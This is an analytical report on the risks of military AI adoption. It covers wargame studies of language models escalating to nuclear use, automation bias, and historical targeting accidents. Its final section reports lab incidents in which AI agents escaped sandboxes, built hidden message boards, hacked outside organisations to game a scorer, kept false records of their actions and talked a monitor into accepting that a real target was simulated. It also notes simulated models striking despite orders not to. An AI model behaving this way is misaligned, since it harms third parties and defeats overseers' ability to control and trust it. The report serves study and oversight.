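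*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use against military forces. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

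All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini deliberately chose it, and only once. The other two cases came from a rule that sometimes made an action more extreme, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule escalated both.

The scoring helps explain why restraint was so rare. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all four it played against the other models. In games with a fixed final turn, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may account for part of the change.

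GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these nuclear experiments, and its behaviour varied enormously:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one step in a crisis, with no game to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power until a known final turn | Every game |
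| Touchent, in English | Win a board game in which a strike has no cost | Every run |

These figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game but only one when it answers a single question. Even so, no single figure could describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to escalate. Testers would need to give the model the goals, deadlines and instructions it would get from a real headquarters. Deadlines are especially important to test, because a staff is most likely to want quick advice when it is running out of time.

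### Older models and newer ones

Earlier models behaved similarly. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run simulated worlds of eight nations for 14 days. Each day, every nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not say that the world was simulated. All five models escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict.

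Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. They also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 later models. Some of those models, such as OpenAI's o1, reason at length before answering, but this did not reduce the danger. The study also found that models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to.

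The 2026 models repeat part of this pattern, since they can still escalate sharply and their answers are still hard to predict. Jensen and colleagues found that nuclear use was rare, but that does not prove that newer models are safer, because the 2024 and 2026 studies used different exercises.

Touchent's game allows a limited comparison between two Claude models. When Alpha was losing in the English version, the older and smaller Haiku 4.5 launched in 10 percent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 90 percent. When the two sides were level, Haiku launched in 33 percent and Opus never did. The newer model was more selective about when to launch, but this does not show that it was more peaceful.

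*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams playing the same game. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

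All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI-enabled weapon choose targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when Lamparth and colleagues added to the briefing that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the aircraft carrier group and avoid escalation.

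The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the team's decisions, and the simulated discussions had too little disagreement. If officers used such a model to play an enemy commander, its decisions might reflect the model's own tendencies more than the enemy's.

### Settings and instructions

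Users can change some of this behaviour without retraining the model. Elbaum and Panter (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025) reran part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They expected it to be harder to restrain than larger models, because its developer had trained it less to avoid harmful answers.

They first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01. This reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent. At a temperature of 1, asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting reduced the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking an opponent reduced the score by 28 percent. A summary of escalation research in fewer than 50 words helped much less.

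Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careless set-up can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. But they tested only one small model, with ten simulations per setting, and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. Prompts can presumably make a model bolder as well as more cautious, and Touchent's prompt, which demanded victory, produced many nuclear strikes.

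A lower temperature might also have made the models more consistent in the study by Jensen and colleagues, who used a setting of 1. But greater consistency would not necessarily have made the models safer, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

A military can benefit from these adjustments only if someone chooses the settings, tests them and checks them again when the supplier changes the model. The Pentagon has been cutting the kind of staff who would do this work.

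### What people do with the advice

A bad recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether human teams took a weapon's reliability into account when recommending rules for its use. They randomly told teams that the AI-enabled weapon had high or low accuracy and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither description had a statistically detectable effect on the rules the teams recommended, though with only 48 teams the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If experts pay so little attention to a weapon's accuracy, measuring it more carefully will protect people only if experts are also trained to use the results.

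In an experiment on automation bias published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Excessive trust was most common among people with a little knowledge of AI. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected participants' decisions.

The size and range of the sample make it unlikely that the pattern is specific to one country. But the participants were members of the public, they faced no real danger, and most had never identified aircraft professionally. Officers may be better at the task, and they work under orders and time pressure that a survey cannot reproduce. The experiment measured participants' existing knowledge of AI but did not train them, so it does not prove that a course would improve their judgment.

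Automation bias could cancel much of the benefit of waiting for a better model. Suppose a targeting tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. If operators catch half the errors, 100 get through. A later version makes only 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, but operators trust it more and catch just one in ten, so 90 get through. The later version makes half as many errors, but the number that get past operators falls by only a tenth. These numbers are invented, and the actual change in trust would depend on the people and the task.

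The simulations with language models cannot test this effect because they leave out the human decision-maker. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people working with the models, to see whether a model's tendencies change people's final decisions. A commander might immediately discard a reckless recommendation but accept a more moderate one without noticing that the model had offered something quite different a minute earlier.

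### Testing during a delay

Delaying adoption keeps this advice from commanders for a time but does not change the advice. A force that waits and then buys a newer model may get better advice, but these experiments do not show that it necessarily will.

Some useful tests would take little time. A force could probably run the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues within the Pentagon's 30-day limit for deploying new models. A full run requires about 47,600 answers from each model (9,514 prompts, each asked five times), but software can collect them. The force could also add its own orders, languages and deadlines, and leave out any hint that the model is taking a test. Officers would still have to judge the answers, because the benchmark does not define which ones are right.

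Experiments with officers take longer. Lamparth and colleagues needed more than 200 experts to study one scenario, and a force would want to repeat the experiment when a new model behaved very differently from the old one. The 30-day rule leaves little time for that. Training operators before they rely on the system could help regardless of which model they receive, but Horowitz and Kahn's results give reason for caution about short courses. An officer with an afternoon's training on a chatbot may trust it more than one who has never used it, without being any better at noticing when it is wrong.

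## Accidents and wars in which forces used automated systems

In March 2003, an American missile crew in Kuwait had a computer's classification of an aircraft on their screen when they misidentified it and killed two British airmen. People in a survey experiment face no such consequences when they misidentify an aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and its crew can fire missiles at those that appear hostile. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should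 answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired at the jet.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, so a friendly jet in a normal descent could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying nearby. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado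 as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, put more weight on the Tornado's faulty transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes. A person approved the shot, but this added little protection because almost everything the crew knew about the aircraft came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

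Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. This time there was a different fault, in which the pulses of several Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could create a "ghost track" that looked like an incoming ballistic missile.

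The Patriot system had not been rushed into service. Its main contractor, Raytheon, had won a contract in 1985 to modernize the software. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. Testers had found that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught operators about it. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said it "remains puzzled" about why the system's weakness in identifying friendly aircraft had never led to a robust fix.

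### Slow development as a cause of accidents

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), in the Texas National Security Review, offers an explanation. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials write all the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end. By then the basic design is too expensive to change. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, before any soldier had used the product.

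He argues that late feedback causes accidents in three ways. Designers produce confusing screens and controls, they fail to discover how people will use the system, and they leave known faults alone because repairs would cost too much. An earlier Patriot failure illustrates the second. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A small rounding error in the system's clock grew the longer the computer ran. After 100 hours it amounted to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Engineers knew of the error and had written a correction, but had not given it priority because they assumed crews would not leave the computer running for so long.

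Ding's oldest main case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on scratch pads, during a fight with Iranian speedboats. Matt Jaffe, a Vietnam veteran and engineer at RCA, the contractor, had argued in the mid-1970s for an indicator that would show this. He recalled that the Navy's contribution to the requirements was a document review and one meeting of a few hours.

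There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked for the old track's altitude would have been given that of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. The Navy's 153-page investigation mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

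In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering let crew at different stations take control of different propellers, and they lost track of who controlled which. Sailors on ships with this system had been switching off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy had announced the contract for the system nine years before the collision but surveyed its crews only after it. They overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

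Ding contrasts this with the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had developed it through repeated testing with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, engineers repaired it within 12 hours while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. The military flew out more than 120,000 people.

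The argument is persuasive about how these accidents happened but weaker as a general comparison of the two methods, because Ding compares three waterfall failures with a single success. He does not examine waterfall systems that worked well or systems that failed despite frequent contact with users, and all his cases are American. He also points out that a failure in Kabul would have stranded a plane, not fired a missile, and doubts that continuous updating suits nuclear command. Two former testing chiefs argue in War on the Rocks for rigorous testing, which is compatible with Ding's argument because a force can involve users early and still have independent testers check the result.

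Ding criticizes the order of the work more than its pace. A programme that followed his advice could still take longer than one that ignored it. His cases therefore do not show that faster adoption is safer, but they do show that an armed force can spend decades on a system without learning what its operators could have quickly explained.

Ding's remedy is hard to apply to frontier models. Armed forces normally first get to use a model after the laboratory has finished training it, which Ding would consider very late. Officers can ask Palantir to change a screen in Maven, but they have much less influence on how Anthropic trains Claude, and Ding warns that incorporating military feedback into off-the-shelf commercial software may cost too much. But laboratories replace their models every few months, so a complaint could in principle affect the next version years sooner than it would have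 at RCA.

### The M-16 and the harm from haste

The M-16 rifle, which American forces received in large numbers as the Vietnam War grew, is the obvious case against adopting weapons quickly. In 1964 the Army approved a different gunpowder for the cartridge, which left more residue in the rifle and made it fire faster than its designers had intended. The Army also omitted a chrome lining that would have protected the chamber from corrosion, and many men went into combat without cleaning kits. Rifles jammed in firefights, and soldiers died trying to clear them.

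More testing of the rifle with its new ammunition in a wet climate would probably have exposed the problem, so haste did harm here in a way that Ding's theory does not predict. But the military was also slow to fix the problem after complaints from the field, which is the kind of failure he describes. Marines' letters home helped bring the matter to Congress, and in 1967 a House subcommittee concluded that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

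### Iran and the school at Minab

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

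The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives an account of Maven by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to hit and when. How much that authority meant depends on how many people shared the work and how long they spent on each target, and the public accounts do not give those numbers.

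On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some other counts are higher. By March, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited by Michigan Public (2026), and the military had opened a formal investigation.

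The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial satellite images that show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and markings for children's games. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility.

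The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had relied on a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial pictures, which showed the school by 2018. Either the image was older than reported or the people using it missed the school.

The officials who described the investigation blamed an accumulation of mistakes. The White House had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check targets. The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, and those who remained never reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence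 its software caused the error. After the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind each target for signs that the target should be disqualified.

These accounts deserve some caution because most of the detail comes from a single Bloomberg investigation, based largely on anonymous officials, which many other outlets have repeated. The Pentagon's report on the school strike remains secret. Lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that in October advisers to Hegseth were telling staff that the report would not be released until after the November elections. By late November the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, according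 to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic.

People had classified the site as military years earlier, so AI probably did not create the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* finds no evidence in the available reporting that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had reached a blunter conclusion in March, based on its own unnamed sources. The later account from the investigation instead concerns what people assumed about the software. If staff believed that Maven would catch an outdated record, they had less reason to look for one themselves. This would be an unusual case of automation bias, since they would have been trusting the machine to do a job that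 its maker says it was never meant to do.

It is not publicly known whether Claude handled the record for the Minab school, but it may have, since The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. A language model given only the old classification could hardly have known about the children, but one that also had the analyst's 2019 note might have noticed the contradiction. Better-integrated AI could therefore conceivably have prevented the strike.

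American forces made mistakes of this kind before they had frontier models. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and an August 2021 strike that killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. In 2022 the Pentagon responded to such failures with a strategy that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm to civilians over the following year. Some of them may have had a stake in it, but nobody at Minab checked who was inside the building, which is the kind of check the strategy called for.

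Delaying the use of Claude would not have corrected the database. It might have reduced the number of targets the staff could prepare for the first day, leaving more time for each. But the White House might have insisted on the same number, with more tired officers working from the same list.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza raised similar questions two years earlier. The Israeli military has publicly described Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, as a way to produce targets quickly. The dispute is mainly about another system, Lavender, which concerns people. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

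According to those officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved it for general use after checking a sample by hand and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. For a junior militant, commanders allowed strikes that they expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

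The military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently. The denial is hard to accept in full, because a data science chief from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the fighting of 2021 in a talk at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The order supports the claim about permitted deaths, but it does not show how much the officers relied on Lavender.

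If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Nobody outside the Israeli military can check this figure. The sample size is unknown, the definition of a militant may have been loose, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. Even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected the families of the men on it, because commanders had separately decided how many bystander deaths they would accept.

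Gaza offers little evidence that slow adoption protects anyone. The Israeli army already had the software when the war began, and by these accounts it relaxed its checks within weeks because it wanted more targets. A long peacetime trial would have helped only if officers had kept to its conditions once the fighting started.

### Combat as a test in Ukraine

Ukraine does much of its weapons testing in combat. It approves its own drones within weeks, and in July 2025 Brave1, the government's defence technology body, opened a scheme through which foreign companies can send weapons to the front and receive reports on how they performed.

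Combat exposes faults that trials miss, partly because the enemy adapts. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. He said Russian jamming cut this to 6 percent within six weeks.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian developer said Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In the same article, a developer named Matviyuk says that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the Russians camouflage them. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions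 such as bad weather. Those figures are for the older computer vision, not Claude. They also have little bearing on Minab, where the missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen.

Combat reveals some errors in automated systems much more readily than others. A drone pilot sees at once that the software has lost a camouflaged tank. But if a long-range missile hits the wrong building, nobody may know until journalists or investigators visit, and a ranking system could consistently overrate one kind of target for a whole campaign without anyone noticing. An armed force that delays adopting AI can learn from Ukraine about jamming and batteries, but will learn less about how headquarters staff misuse software recommendations.

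### What accident cases can tell a force that waits

A shortage of time did not cause the accidents above. In the American cases, someone had seen the problem or a sign of it years before.

| Accident | Time since the system's start | Earlier sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 19 years after the Aegis contract | An engineer asked for a display showing climb or descent |
| Patriot, 2003 | 18 years after the software contract | Testers found that it might mistake aircraft for missiles |
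| McCain, 2017 | 9 years after the contract | Crews switched off the touch screen |
| Minab, 2026 | 9 years after Maven began | An analyst recorded changes at the site |

Hindsight makes this pattern look stronger than it is. After an accident, investigators search for an earlier warning and usually find one, but nobody collects the warnings that no accident followed. Ding reduces this problem for Aegis by using a congressional audit whose interviews ended months before the Vincennes fired. No such record is available for Minab.

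Cases like these show that harm occurred and, when the evidence is good, how it occurred, but they don't give an accident rate. Ding counts the three Patriot incidents as a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in 2003, but 12 is a small sample, and in one of the three the F-16 fired, not the Patriot. For Iran, the total of 13,000 strikes is known, but the number of mistaken ones is not, because a wrong target usually comes to light only when someone investigates it. So these records don't show whether Maven made mistakes more or less often than staffs without it. Semafor raises the possibility that automation could be safer on average and still kill more people by mistake, because it allows so many more strikes.

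### Whether AI has caused an escalation

There is no well-documented case of AI starting or widening a conflict between states. In the Iran war, political leaders chose to attack, and the software then helped their forces do so faster. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, which may have serious legal and diplomatic consequences. But the two countries were already at war, so it would be hard to isolate this one strike's effect on what Iran did next.

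The closest precedents involve older software. In 1979 training data entered American missile-warning computers and appeared as a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate before officers recognized the error. The shootdown of the Iranian airliner in 1988 could have widened the fighting in the Gulf, but Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was entering the war.

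Ding considers an accident at sea one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China. A confusing touch screen caused the McCain to hit a Liberian-registered tanker. If it had hit a Chinese warship instead, the two governments would have had a crisis to manage, and Beijing would have been very unlikely to believe that a touch screen was the cause.

The lack of a known AI case is only mildly reassuring. Militaries have used frontier models in planning for a very short time, and a government that went on alert because of a machine's false warning would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

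## Dangers recorded inside frontier laboratories

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The companies describe no military user in any of these incidents. Slower military adoption would not have prevented them, because the harm happened during the developers' own tests.

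### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. It had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a research model that the company never intended to release.

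The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent could not finish a training task because it lacked a file, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and left their own, and the store became an unauthorized message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

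On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that staff linked to agents taking the ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI's repair incidentally wiped the message board, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers handling the response did not realize how much the agents had been communicating.

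By 8 July, agents had built a new message board and regained internet access. They combined login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. From 11 to 13 July, they ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had returned to the internet. By then they were also taking control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

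Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on the unreleased model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

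The agents were trying to pass their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents soon found ways to produce correct answers without doing the work, but they expected the automatic scorer to read their records and reject those answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found.

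Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined in anyway. One held off running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what the agents had done, although the investigators found only small trials of the technique.

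The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them, since copies of the same model had joined the attack.

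### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organizations. In each run, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

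The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, realized the company was real and continued the attack, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a security company's stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into an organization's web application but stopped when it realized its target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

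Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It withdrew that description in September, after a longer study. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

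Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of danger, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was a simulation. In an imitation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before taking such an action, the newer models had always stated that the environment was simulated, which was true, so nobody knows how well the result predicts their behaviour on real systems.

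Anthropic and its contractor ran all these tests, and no armed force was involved. The closest to a state user in the summer's records is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests. Meta has also reported that a model escaped a sandbox during internal testing.

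These records come from organizations that looked for problems and published them. Anthropic found its incidents only because a rival's disclosure prompted it to search, so other laboratories' silence is weak evidence that nothing similar has happened to them.

### The developer as first user

A laboratory's staff are usually the first to rely on a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests.

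Internal use therefore created the danger and also led OpenAI to discover it. If a laboratory uses a model internally and fixes what goes wrong before selling it, an armed force receives a better model without delaying its own adoption. But the laboratory is exposed to the danger during that trial.

In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, the company exempted safety, security and alignment work, and wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than half the 30 days the Pentagon allows itself to deploy a newly released model. The two periods start at different points, but the comparison shows how soon a company can start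 using a model internally after training it.

### Shorter tests and faster training

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can put far more questions to a model in a day than people can, but they find only the faults that someone has thought to test for. Claude went wrong in a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope, a situation Anthropic had never tested.

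Haste can also affect training, before testing begins. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on simulated tasks, called environments, and earns rewards for completing them. If a task has a loophole, the model learns that cheating earns rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. When it froze changes for about a month and inspected the environments it was using, it found problems in more than 10 percent. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

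Anthropic then tested the effect of such faults by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own rewards and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several models Anthropic had released behaved as badly. The experiment is stronger causal evidence than the incident reports, although an ordinary training run contains a much smaller proportion of faulty tasks. It suggests that a company that rushes its training preparation may make its models more prone to do harm, and customers cannot undo that by adopting the models later.

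Competition affects whether a laboratory feels able to slow down. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues in which every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's change, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the change also weakens the commitment to pause in a close race, when every competitor has the most reason to cut corners.

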